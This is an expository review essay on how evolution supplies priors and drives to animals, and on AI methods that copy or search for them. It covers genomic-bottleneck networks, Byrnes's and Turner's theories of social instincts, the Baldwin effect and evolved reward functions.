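Many newborn animals have only weak, short-lived preferences, which is surprising if finding the mother is so important. *Multiple weak biases support adaptive choices without prior experience* (Versace and de Bivort, 2026) offers a mathematical model of why weak preferences could be useful. A single cue is often misleading because irrelevant objects can share it, but several cues are less likely to occur together by chance. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026), which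 announced the model, gives the example of reddish colour, upward movement and changes in speed. Together, these are a much better sign of a mother hen than any one alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of the objects a chick encounters is a hen, and that each of the three cues is present in 90% of hens and 10% of other objects, independently of the other cues. If the chick notices one cue, the chance that the object is a hen is only 8%. With two cues the chance is 45%, and with all three it is 88%. A strong attraction to any one cue would therefore usually lead the chick to the wrong object, but three weak attractions can add up to a strong response when all the cues are present. Combining cues helps less if they also tend to occur together in other objects.

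The model predicts that innate biases favour cues that are common in the target and rare elsewhere. The chicks' preference for red fits this prediction. Queen Mary University of London suggests that the same strategy could reduce the training that AI systems need, but mentions tests on artificial systems only as future work.

### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues turned Zador's argument into an algorithm. In their method, a small "genomic" network generates the starting connection strengths of a large network, which performs the task. Every unit in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. By doing this for every pair, it can set the connections of a network hundreds of times its own size.

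The researchers train the two networks in turn:

1. They train the large network briefly on the task.
2. They train the small network to reproduce the large network's connection strengths as closely as it can.
3. They give the large network the strengths that the small one produces, and begin again.

The aim is to minimise

J = E₀ + γH,

where E₀ is the large network's error before training, H is the amount of information in the small network, and γ determines how heavily size counts against accuracy. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues chose a size for the small network and then minimised the error.

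The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things such as cats and cars. Both have ten categories, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on images not used in training.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
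| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

This innate ability depended on how the connection strengths were arranged. When the researchers shuffled them in the digit network, its initial accuracy fell to chance, but the network then learned unusually quickly. The method also worked for the video game BeamRider, where a network with about 3,500-fold compression played nearly as well from the start as a trained one.

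On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started out ahead of networks with random starting strengths but then improved along the same curve, so this advantage did not make them learn faster. The method also differs from biological inheritance, because the small network inherits what the large one has learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and chose it for efficiency.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to short-term memory. A reservoir is a network that keeps its internal connections fixed and learns only how to read out an answer. The paper's reservoir is a chain of copies of one module. It receives binary digits one at a time and has to report, for example, whether the last few included an odd or even number of ones. Each time the network mastered one length, the researchers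 added another copy to handle one more digit. They either trained the links between modules directly or trained a small network to generate them.

With direct training, each new module of 80 units adds 6,400 connection strengths to learn, while the small network hardly grows. Networks with generated links could solve equally hard tasks, and those with small modules withstood random changes to the links better. The generator reused much the same pattern of links in each module, with average correlations between modules of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. A second memory task gave similar results. However, both tasks suit compact rules, since each extra digit poses much the same problem as the last. Some generators were also slow to make progress, depending on their random starting values.

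### Practising on samples from a prior

With the genomic bottleneck, training has to find a useful bias. A designer who already knows what bias a network should have can instead train it on tasks that reflect that bias. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this with artificial languages in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

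Their method, inductive bias distillation, has three steps. First, they wrote a Bayesian model that gives higher probability to languages with short definitions. Second, they drew thousands of languages from this model. Third, for each language, they trained a temporary copy of the network on some strings (the inner loop) and tested it on others. They then used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting connection strengths (the outer loop), so that the next copy would learn that language better. After many rounds, the original network can quickly learn languages of this kind.

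McCoy and Griffiths tested their network on 56 languages that it had not practiced on. An ordinary network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many examples to reach the same score. Their network scored nearly as well as an existing Bayesian learner and took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days.

This speed made it practical to train the network on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children. It predicted the next word only slightly better than an ordinary network, with a perplexity of 19.67 against 19.75. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Some networks with less data benefited more. Small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text had a perplexity of 51.2 with the practice and 57.4 without it.

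*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that McCoy and Griffiths's network has acquired a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data however long it learns. The network's earlier training only gives it favourable starting weights, and McCoy and Griffiths stopped training it on each new language after a few passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued the training, the network got worse at predicting new strings, a sign that it was memorising its examples.

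Well and colleagues also object that the original test counted only the 25 most common strings in a language. In one language, every string is a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network scored perfectly on the original test, but it could match the Bs to the As only up to 38 of each. The Bayesian learner had found the rule itself, which works for any length.

The network's starting point is still a prior in the broad sense used in machine learning. Well and colleagues compare the network with the Bayesian learner, so they do not challenge the network's advantage over an ordinary network when training is brief. But their results suggest that a bias in starting strengths can wear off, whereas the forager's Beta prior always stays in the calculation.

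### Can a rule for one task help with another?

A compact rule may capture only the peculiarities of the task it came from. Shuvaev and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a small network trained on handwritten digits to generate the starting connection strengths for a larger network that would classify pictures of clothing. The larger network learned somewhat more slowly than one with random starting strengths, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suspect that both tasks were too simple to require general knowledge of images.

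Transfer worked better from the CIFAR-10 photographs to pictures of house numbers. A network with random starting strengths needed about 20 passes through the training images, while one with generated starting strengths needed only one. Copying every strength from a trained network gave the same result but required transferring 92 times as many numbers.

The benefit depended on which layers the network inherited. When the researchers generated only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer directly. When they generated only the last two layers, the network learned more slowly than it did from a random start. The early layers of an image network usually detect simple features, such as edges, that occur in almost any picture. The last layers combine features in ways that suit particular categories. Shuvaev and colleagues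 note a parallel in animals, whose early visual stages are more alike across species than the later ones.

Experiments with a simulated cheetah that earns rewards for running forward provide further evidence that compression can help with transfer. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to tumble or slide on its back, which could earn as much reward as running. With a compressed starting network, it ran normally. When gravity was increased by half, the cheetah with the compressed start did poorly at first but adapted faster than one that inherited a complete trained network. The compression in this experiment was only about fivefold.

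McCoy and Griffiths' results for English also depend on how well the prior matches the task. Their artificial languages often repeat a unit many times, much as English does in phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". The practised network usually handled long chains like this better than the ordinary one. On one test of English grammar, its advantage almost disappeared when the researchers removed the sentences with such chains (73.3% correct against 73.2%).

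These results support building in features that recur across the tasks a machine will face and leaving the rest to learning, but it is hard to know which features will recur. Evolution has tested its wiring rules in an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. A designer who compresses a network trained on one collection of images has much less evidence about what to keep.

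## The case for copying drives instead of knowledge

Zador infers from the small size of the genome that animals inherit compact rules for wiring a brain. Other researchers start from the same fact and conclude that evolution mainly supplies rewards, leaving each animal to learn most of what it knows. One of them is Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, he divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks engineers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored which signals a learner should try to improve. Many systems learn from one simple signal, such as how well they predict the next word. Marblestone suspects that the brain has a great many signals, which train different areas and switch on at different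 ages.

Anyone who holds this view has to explain how evolution could reward something that an animal must first learn to recognise. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised this problem in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. A desire for the smell of food is easy to explain, because a smell is a chemical and evolution only has to connect the receptors for it to a reward. Sutskever believes the desire for others to think well of us is innate too, but no receptor detects social standing. A person has to infer it from words, glances and background knowledge, using concepts learned through experience. Sutskever knew of no good theory of how evolution could make people want it.

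### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has proposed an answer based on a division of the brain that he describes in *Two subsystems* (published in 2022, revised in January 2026). The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning rules and general layout are innate, but its adjustable connections start with random strengths, so at first it produces nothing useful. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains the hunger circuits described earlier and innate reactions such as goosebumps in the cold, and it sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

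Byrnes thinks that squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status mainly because their steering subsystems reward different things. Their cortices may learn in much the same way, just as one learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on what earns a reward.

The steering subsystem can also act without any learning. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, often a swooping bird, and this circuit connects directly to one that makes them run. This is useful when the first mistake could be fatal. Byrnes's theory therefore allows for the newborn abilities that Zador emphasises. He and Zador differ more over how much ready-made structure the cortex has.

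The mouse's escape circuit needs its own source of visual information. The visual cortex may learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but the cells that do so will differ from one mouse to the next. The genome therefore cannot specify which cortical cells should trigger the escape. According to Byrnes, this is why mammals have a second, largely innate visual system in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem.

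Sutskever's puzzle is a harder version of the same difficulty, because the superior colliculus can detect an expanding shape but not a loss of respect. Byrnes calls it a symbol grounding problem, borrowing a term for the question of how abstract symbols become connected to what they represent.

### How a word can trigger an innate reaction

In Patel's interview *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone explains Byrnes's answer with the example of a spider. The steering subsystem might contain a crude detector for small, dark, high-contrast things moving quickly towards the body. When the detector fires, the person flinches, and the flinch acts as a negative reward, so the person learns to avoid whatever leads to that situation. But the detector would not respond if someone said, "There's a spider on your back."

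A learned predictor, perhaps in the amygdala, fills this gap. It receives signals from the learned model of the world and uses them to predict whether the person is about to flinch. Each flinch shows what the predictor should have output a moment earlier. Signals that helped predict the flinch gain influence over the predictor, and unhelpful ones lose it. Brain cells that represent spiders therefore gain influence. The same cells become active when the person hears the word "spider", so the predictor responds to the word too.

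In Byrnes's own version, from *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first published in 2024), a spider triggers bodily arousal instead of a flinch, but the mechanism is the same. The predictor's output can set off the innate reaction by itself, which is why people can shudder at a spider they have only heard about. He notes that the innate detector may respond to a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that is sitting still.

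A simple learning rule illustrates how the predictor could pick out the right concept. Let xᵢ be 1 when concept i is active and 0 when it is not, and let wᵢ be that concept's influence. The prediction is p = Σwᵢxᵢ. The steering subsystem supplies y, which is 1 if the person reacts and 0 otherwise. After each event, every influence changes by

Δwᵢ = η(y − p)xᵢ,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose that η is 0.5 and both influences start at zero. A child sees a spider in the basement, returns and finds no spider, and then has both experiences again. The influence of "spider" is now 0.63 and that of "basement" is 0.19. With more visits they would approach 1 and 0. If someone mentions a spider at this point, the predictor's output is 0.63, although there is no spider to see.

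When someone only mentions a spider, the innate detector does not fire, so this rule would count the prediction as an error and gradually erase it. To prevent this, Byrnes proposes that the predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to what they see. During imagination or memory, the learning rate is zero or close to it, so the predictor still responds but changes little or not at all.

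Attention also helps the predictor learn about the right thing. If a spider appears while a person is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, a simple predictor would associate Swift with fear. In Byrnes's account, the brainstem involuntarily draws the person's attention to the spider, which pushes the daydream out of mind before the predictor learns. Attention plays a similar role in Heyes and colleagues' explanation of why people readily learn about snakes.

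A critic objected that the predictor should still learn to fear everything else present when the spider appears, including the corner of the room and a bystander. In a comment on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes replied that attention moves about ten times a second, so the frightened person is mostly thinking about the spider when the reaction occurs. Repeated experience would also weaken accidental associations, as it did with the basement, but a single fright would not.

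Other researchers had already suggested that simple innate cues could teach complex concepts. Marblestone cites a computational model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012. It starts with a detector for events in which one object makes another move, and treats the likely cause as a hand. Once it can recognise hands, it uses them to learn to follow a person's gaze, on the assumption that people tend to look towards hands. The model makes Byrnes's general idea more plausible, but social standing, unlike hands and eyes, can't be seen directly.

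### From spiders to social standing

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, later revised), Byrnes says he thinks people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired. Young children crave admiration even when it brings no obvious benefit. Byrnes would be happier to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. He also believes that the desire exists in every culture but varies between individuals, much as sensitivity to pain does. These observations are informal, and some could also result from learning, since people discover early in life that admiration often brings rewards.

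In his proposed mechanism, innate detectors for other people respond to cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking. A predictor learns to anticipate the detectors' output, so just thinking about someone can produce an internal signal that another person is involved.

The brain also needs some indication of what the other person feels. Byrnes suggests it gets this from an overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. Suppose a predictor has learned to predict a wince from the thought "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same brain cells, so it produces a weaker version of the same prediction. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is fast and involuntary, and it need not lead to kindness. In envy, briefly sensing someone else's happiness feels unpleasant.

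The steering subsystem must then distinguish the other person's feeling from the thinker's own. Byrnes proposes that thinking of another person briefly draws attention away from one's own body. During that moment, innate circuits treat any predicted feeling as the other person's. If the thinker likes that person and the feeling is pleasant, the circuits produce a reward.

The same circuit could make people want admiration. It would be especially active in a person when someone else has just turned and made eye contact with them, which is often when that other person is thinking about them. If the circuit rewards a person for someone else's pleasure, it would therefore often reward them for pleasing others by being who they are. If this is right, evolution could produce a desire for admiration without an innate detector for social standing.

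Each step adds an assumption, and Byrnes is less confident about the later ones. He considers the innate detectors and learned predictors well established, but describes his specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. He proposes empathetic simulations partly because he can think of no other way to build most social instincts within his model. This is weak support if the model is wrong, and he acknowledges that some readers may prefer to reject the model. He still calls the theory a sketch in the latest version of his preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

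Marblestone is enthusiastic about the theory but calls it "very speculative". He told Patel that it is hard to say what the next experiment should be. In Asterisk, he writes that testing the details would probably require very large brain-mapping projects, followed by years of work.

### Short reward rules and varied brain cells

A general argument for copying drives is that reward rules need little space in the genome. Patel suggested that a reward function is about one line of Python, so evolution could easily write a thousand of them, and Marblestone agreed. If each line had eighty characters of eight bits, a thousand lines would take 640,000 bits, about one ten-thousandth of what the human genome can hold by Zador's figures. A comment on *The heritability of human values* gives a more cautious estimate of thousands of lines for the innate reward circuitry, compared with millions or billions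 for a description of everything an adult likes or wants.

A line of code can be misleadingly short, however, because an instruction to flinch at a spider depends on a spider detector, which the genome must also specify. Patel similarly pointed out that many different reactions have to connect to the steering subsystem's visual system. Marblestone replied that this is a reason to expect the genome to devote a lot of its space to the steering subsystem. He compared the cortex with a standard artificial network, whose code hardly grows when a designer adds more layers.

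Research on brain cells gives some support to this picture. Marblestone expects many cell types where innate circuits are common, and fewer where one general pattern repeats, because cells of different types carry different chemical markers for wiring. According to Asterisk, a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.

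This finding suggests that the brain has more innate detail below the cortex than within it, but not that most of this detail specifies rewards. The same regions help control breathing, temperature and movement, which also require specialised circuits. Zador could equally cite the finding as evidence for inherited wiring.

Fruit flies offer more direct evidence of varied training signals. They have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a brain region involved in learning associations. Each compartment could learn to predict something different, as Byrnes's predictors do.

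Songbirds show that a reward can depend on a learned memory. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress this correction. The bird needs to inherit only a desire to copy the song and a way to compare its copy with the memory, not the song itself. This is perhaps the best support for the idea that innate rewards can use learned content, although matching two sounds is much easier than judging what another person thinks.

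The hypothalamus also contributes to social drives in mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified neurons there that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when mice meet again. But mice can detect company by smell and touch, so such a drive does not require the abstract concepts that make human social desires puzzling.

### Drives for machines

Marblestone hopes better training signals would help explain how brains learn so much from so little data. Byrnes is more concerned with what a machine would come to want. In *Two subsystems*, he argues that an AI built like a brain would need a drive for curiosity, at least early in training. It might also need a drive to pay attention to people and language, since curiosity alone could lead it to fixate on something like the shapes of clouds.

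Byrnes does not think kindness is necessary for intelligence, because some highly capable people seem to lack the usual social instincts. Designers could therefore build a capable machine with drives unlike those of any animal. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he describes the reward function as a slot in the source code that future programmers will have to fill. He wants researchers to understand human social drives before then, so that designers can choose to copy the ones behind compassion. Marblestone acknowledges that this work may be of little use for AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design.

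Yann LeCun, who rejected Marcus's list of innate machinery, does build drives into his own proposed design. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an agent with a learned model of the world and a cost module, which measures how bad a situation is. The cost of a state s is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

Designers fix the intrinsic cost (IC) in advance, and training cannot change it. It plays the role of pain, hunger and other basic drives. TC comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The agent uses its world model to predict the results of different actions and chooses the ones with the lowest expected cost. According to Asterisk, this design overlaps substantially with Byrnes's picture of the brain. The intrinsic cost corresponds to the steering subsystem's rewards, and the critic corresponds to a predictor of those rewards.

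LeCun's proposed drives include simple ones, such as keeping an energy supply full, and social ones, such as a preference for seeing joy in nearby humans. A battery sensor can measure energy directly, but a fixed cost function can reward the sight of joy only if it responds to the right part of a representation the agent has learned. The proposal therefore faces Sutskever's puzzle once it goes beyond simple bodily needs.

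Sutskever suggested to Patel that emotions may act as people's value function, an estimate of future reward. He thought that evolution had built part of this function into people, and that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are fairly simple. He described a man who had lost his emotions to brain damage, and who took hours to choose his socks and made bad financial decisions.

The post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) questions this example because the man may have kept some emotions and the damage may have affected his reasoning directly. It also disputes that emotions are simple, citing distinctions such as the one between shame and guilt. Even if Sutskever is right, his suggestion goes further than the claim that evolution supplies rewards, because a value function judges prospects as well as results. Byrnes's predictors offer a middle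 position, in which people learn what to expect but innate reactions determine what the predictors learn to anticipate.

### Turner's argument about learned concepts

In his July 2022 essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner argues that the genome cannot directly attach rewards to most of the things people care about. He begins with a designer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained AI will probably have a concept of a tree, but the designer cannot write a program in advance to find it, because nobody knows before training which parts of the network will represent it. Turner thinks evolution faces the same obstacle with human concepts such as death, so it cannot hard-wire a circuit that makes people afraid whenever they think about dying. He applies the same reasoning to thoughts about family, cheating and social status.

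The genome could wire a circuit to a concept if that concept formed in roughly the same place in every brain. Turner responds that the brains of people blind from birth organise themselves quite differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept "person" would miss its target in them. If that circuit made people care about others, blind people should care less, and they do not. He concludes that such a circuit either does not exist or is not important. He allows that the genome might find concepts in other ways, but he gave only about a 3% chance that it has access to several interesting kinds of thought, down from an earlier estimate as high as 8%.

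Turner's argument allows for innate reactions to things the senses detect directly. For example, the genome could specify a detector for cute faces that connects to cells in the retina, whose positions are predictable, and triggers a reward.

Byrnes can accept much of this. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* opens by linking its argument to his work on symbol grounding. The genome does not need to specify where a concept will form, because his predictors learn which signals are useful. It specifies only a reaction and a circuit that learns to anticipate that reaction. Turner also accepts that the genome can influence people's values indirectly. They still disagree about how precisely such indirect means can work.

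In the comments on Turner's essay, one reader proposed that evolution uses innate cues that only roughly match a concept early in life, as in imprinting, and lets learning refine the match. Turner replied that imprinting relies on things an animal can sense, and he could not think of a simple cue that would reliably attach to the thought that someone is cheating. Another reader suggested that the cues come from inside the body. In this account, the thought of a dangerous person with a weapon sets off old bodily reactions, and the brain learns to predict and avoid them. This could work for fear, but Turner did not see how it made love for one's family easier to explain.

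Byrnes's theory leaves open which innate signals produce each social desire, and how a predictor stays attached to a concept that changes as a person learns. He describes a version for young geese in which the predictor for "mother" stops learning roughly sixteen hours after hatching. A reader of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* objected that such a predictor would become less accurate as the bird's other concepts developed. Byrnes replied that this might not happen, but that a predictor that kept learning from its own guesses could gradually go wrong.

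In Turner's account, evolution provides only simple rewards and general learning systems, which leaves it unclear why nearly everyone comes to care about other people. Similar experiences may be part of the explanation. If so, a machine with human drives might need something like a human childhood to acquire human values. One reader of his essay suggested looking for a gene whose only noticeable effect is to change how people think about seeking power. Such a gene would be evidence that evolution can adjust a particular social desire, even if nobody yet knew how, but it would be hard to show that the gene had no other effects.

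## The case for letting a search find the priors

Designers who copy an animal's wiring or drives need to know which ones matter, and nobody does yet. Marcus could not say which innate machinery would help across many kinds of task, and Byrnes calls his account of social drives a sketch. Some researchers would therefore copy evolution instead, using an outer loop to search for useful biases.

### How the two loops fit together

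Dupoux and colleagues describe a learner with three parts. System A learns by observing, as a baby does when learning to recognise faces. System B learns by acting, as a child does when learning to walk. System M controls which data reach the other two, when each learns, and what internal rewards they receive. It responds to the learner's uncertainty, to bodily signals such as energy level and pain, and to sights that mattered to the learner's ancestors, such as a looming shape.

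In current AI, engineers do most of System M's work by choosing the data, the rewards and the order of training, and the finished model learns almost nothing from its own experience. Dupoux and colleagues want to automate this work, but the three systems are hard to build separately. System A needs data from System B's actions, System B needs System A's model of the world to act sensibly, and System M needs reliable measures of how well both are doing.

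Their solution is to have the outer loop find all three together. The compact code φ determines how each life begins and, through System M, how it unfolds:

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

The first line describes birth, and the second describes one step of learning in the environment, Env. Systems A and B change at every step, while M stays fixed for life. The outer loop searches for the φ that minimises L(A₀…Aₙ, B₀…Bₙ), a score for the whole life. Designers write only this score and the environments. In LeCun's 2022 design, people fixed the basic drives by hand, but in this later proposal, which he co-wrote, the search could set them through M.

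No one has yet built such a learner, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous ones are probably decades away. The evidence that the procedure can work comes from much smaller systems.

### How learning can help evolution

Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) uses a small simulation to show that learning in the inner loop can help the outer loop's search, even though, as in nature, offspring do not inherit what their parents learned.

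Each organism in the simulation has a network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (a switch that the organism sets for itself). Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible arrangements is useful. The others are equally worthless, so 19 correct connections are no better than none. The organisms learn by setting their switches at random on each trial and stopping if they hit on the good arrangement.

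Suppose that half the genes start as ?, that the rest are split evenly between 1 and 0, and that each organism makes 1,000 trials. About one organism in 315 has no wrong gene. Some of these have too many switches to find the answer in time, so about one in 1,800 of all organisms succeeds. If organisms could not learn, only about one in a million would be born with the good arrangement. Learning helps because a trial takes far less time and energy than producing a new organism. It does not reduce the number of guesses, since the learners would make nearly two million trials for each success.

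Selection can then improve on these first successes. An organism with ten switches and no wrong genes needs about 1,000 trials on average, while one with five needs about 32. If early success brings more offspring, correct genes gradually replace the switches. Selection pressure fades when few switches remain, since an organism with three needs only about eight trials. This process is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of the right genes, which would otherwise be useless.

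Without learning, Hinton and Nowlan's simulation never solved the problem. Even when an organism had all 20 correct genes, mating with a different organism would usually break up the combination.

VentureBeat's *New deep reinforcement learning technique helps AI to evolve* describes a system that evolves the bodies of simulated agents. Each agent inherits a body plan but nothing its parents learned. The search produced successful agents with two, three and four legs, and it seemed to favour bodies that made learning faster.

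Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem. They acknowledged that learning matters much less when evolution can reach a solution through small improvements, and that nobody knew how often natural problems can be solved that way. More than thirty years later, Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution*, still found no general agreement on whether combining learning with evolution produces better solutions in artificial systems than evolution alone. In his own experiments, the benefit of learning depended on conditions such as the amount of noise during learning and selection.

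Hinton and Nowlan also gave their organisms the ability to recognise the good arrangement of switches when they find it. Without that ability, the organisms would go on changing their switches. Evolution has to give a real learner some way of telling success from failure before learning can guide evolution.

### Searching for rewards

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let evolution supply this ability as well. They simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid predators, with natural selection as the only feedback. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life and turned what the creature sensed into a score for how good its situation was. The action network chose what to do, starting with inherited connection strengths and learning to repeat actions that raised the score.

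No programmer told the creatures what to value. A creature whose evaluation network favoured being near predators would learn to approach them and probably die without offspring. Populations that combined evolution with learning survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of the two.

In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave this idea a general form, known as the optimal reward framework. It starts with a fitness function F and a set of candidate reward functions. For each candidate r, a learner lives in many worlds drawn from the range it might encounter, and each life produces a history h. The optimal reward function is

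r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where E is the average over lives. The learner tries to maximise r and never sees F.

Real learners have short lives and explore clumsily, so the best reward for them may not be fitness itself. Only a learner with unlimited time and ability could do no better than to pursue fitness directly. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) notes in its summary of the 2009 work that the search found useful rewards that differed from the fitness they served.

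One of the 2009 test worlds is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, and thirst does not directly affect it. But the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of one in ten at each step. Agents scored higher on fitness when their reward also favoured not being thirsty.

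A new agent that wanders at random and receives a reward only when it is not hungry learns nothing useful until it has drunk, reached the food before thirst returned, and eaten. If thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step and the agent takes fifty steps to wander from the water to the food, its chance of arriving without thirst is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Even after a success, a simple learner gives most of the credit to the last few steps, so it needs many more successes to discover the value of drinking. An agent that is also rewarded for relieving its thirst can learn to drink after its first few visits to the water. It then explores without thirst more often, which gives it more chances to discover that it can eat.

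A reward for relieving thirst can also be too strong. Suppose that the food is ten steps from the water, and that the agent receives f for each step on which it eats and w for each step on which it is not thirsty. It could stay at the water and keep drinking, which would earn w at every step. Or it could drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returned, and walk back, turning round early if it became thirsty on the way. In that case it would eat on about 20% of its steps and be free of thirst on about 57%. Its average reward would be

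0.20f + 0.57w,

which is more than w only if w is a little less than half of f. With a larger w, the agent would earn more by staying at the water, and it would never eat. A search that counts meals would reject such a reward.

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) used the same framework to study a reward inspired by pain. Their agents lived in a 7-by-7 grid, and fitness was the number of steps they spent at the food. Some candidate rewards subtracted a "pain" term, the agent's estimated probability of being in pain. Petrowski and Gašić took two versions of this estimate from models of normal and chronic pain in people. The table shows the average fitness over 300 lives for the best reward of each kind.

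| Reward | Food stays in place (2,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1,859 | 1,587 |
| Food minus normal pain | 2,280 | 3,102 |
| Food minus chronic pain | 2,266 | 4,143 |

The agent's estimate of pain depends on whether its other rewards are negative. In the cases shown here they never are, since food gives a positive reward and everything else gives zero. The estimate therefore settles at a constant value, and the pain term subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's reward at every step. With chronic pain and moving food, the search found weights that make the total reward about −0.7 for a step without food and about zero for a step at the food.

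Such a penalty probably helps by encouraging exploration. Agents of this kind often start with every action valued at zero, so actions that fail to find food come to look worse than untried ones. The agent therefore keeps searching, and when the food moves, it soon finds it again. This would also explain why pain did not help in the fixed world when the reward already compared each outcome with a constant aspiration level, since that comparison imposes a similar penalty. Like the reward for relieving thirst, the penalty is useful because the learner is limited, and the learner's total reward can stay negative throughout a very successful life.

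Muszyński and colleagues searched for reward signals for an agent playing the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions, one behind each paddle and one between them, and assigned each region a reward of 0 or 1, which the agent received when the ball was there. This gave only eight possible signals, so they tested them all. When the goal was to keep the ball in play for as long as possible, the surviving signal rewarded the agent when the ball was between the paddles. A designer would probably not have chosen this signal, because it also rewarded the agent when the ball went past the opponent, which ended the rally. When the goal was to lose, a signal that never gave any reward survived, because an agent that learns nothing loses anyway.

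### Using language models to write rewards

The searches above chose from rewards that designers had largely laid out in advance. In Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, large language models write the candidates as short programs. Each program is paired with a policy, and the system repeats four steps:

1. It trains a new policy on each new reward program.
2. It tests every policy under every reward in the population.
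3. It keeps a reward and its policy only if that policy does better on the reward than every other policy and a policy that acts at random.
4. One language model, the Planner, chooses up to three parents for each new reward and describes the behaviour it should encourage. Another, the Mutator, writes the program.

Because training time is limited, a policy trained on one reward sometimes does worse on it than a policy trained on another. Step 3 therefore removes rewards that are too hard to learn in the time available, as well as rewards that other policies already satisfy better.

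Bolouri and colleagues tested the system on a card-handling environment and three simulated control tasks, in which agents balance a pole, hop or run. The final policies were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the Planner, and 2.5 times as diverse as those from a version that wrote each reward independently. They also had the highest average score on their own rewards, though only slightly, which suggests they were at least no worse than the others. These results come from only three runs per environment.

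To test whether the policies were useful for other tasks, the researchers froze 15 surviving policies from each run in the card environment and trained a controller to switch between them on ten new tasks. After 10,000 episodes of practice, the controller won more often than it lost against policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. This comparison leaves out the training the 15 policies received as they evolved, so the method saves training overall only if a designer can reuse the policies on enough tasks.

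Habitats has no overall goal like the number of meals. It keeps any reward that passes its test, which is closer to how Hamidi and Deacon (2025) describe evolution in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They argue that evolution produces new ways of living as well as improving organisms on one scale, and that any organism that survives and reproduces can persist. Grass and grasshoppers both succeed, and it makes little sense to ask which is better.

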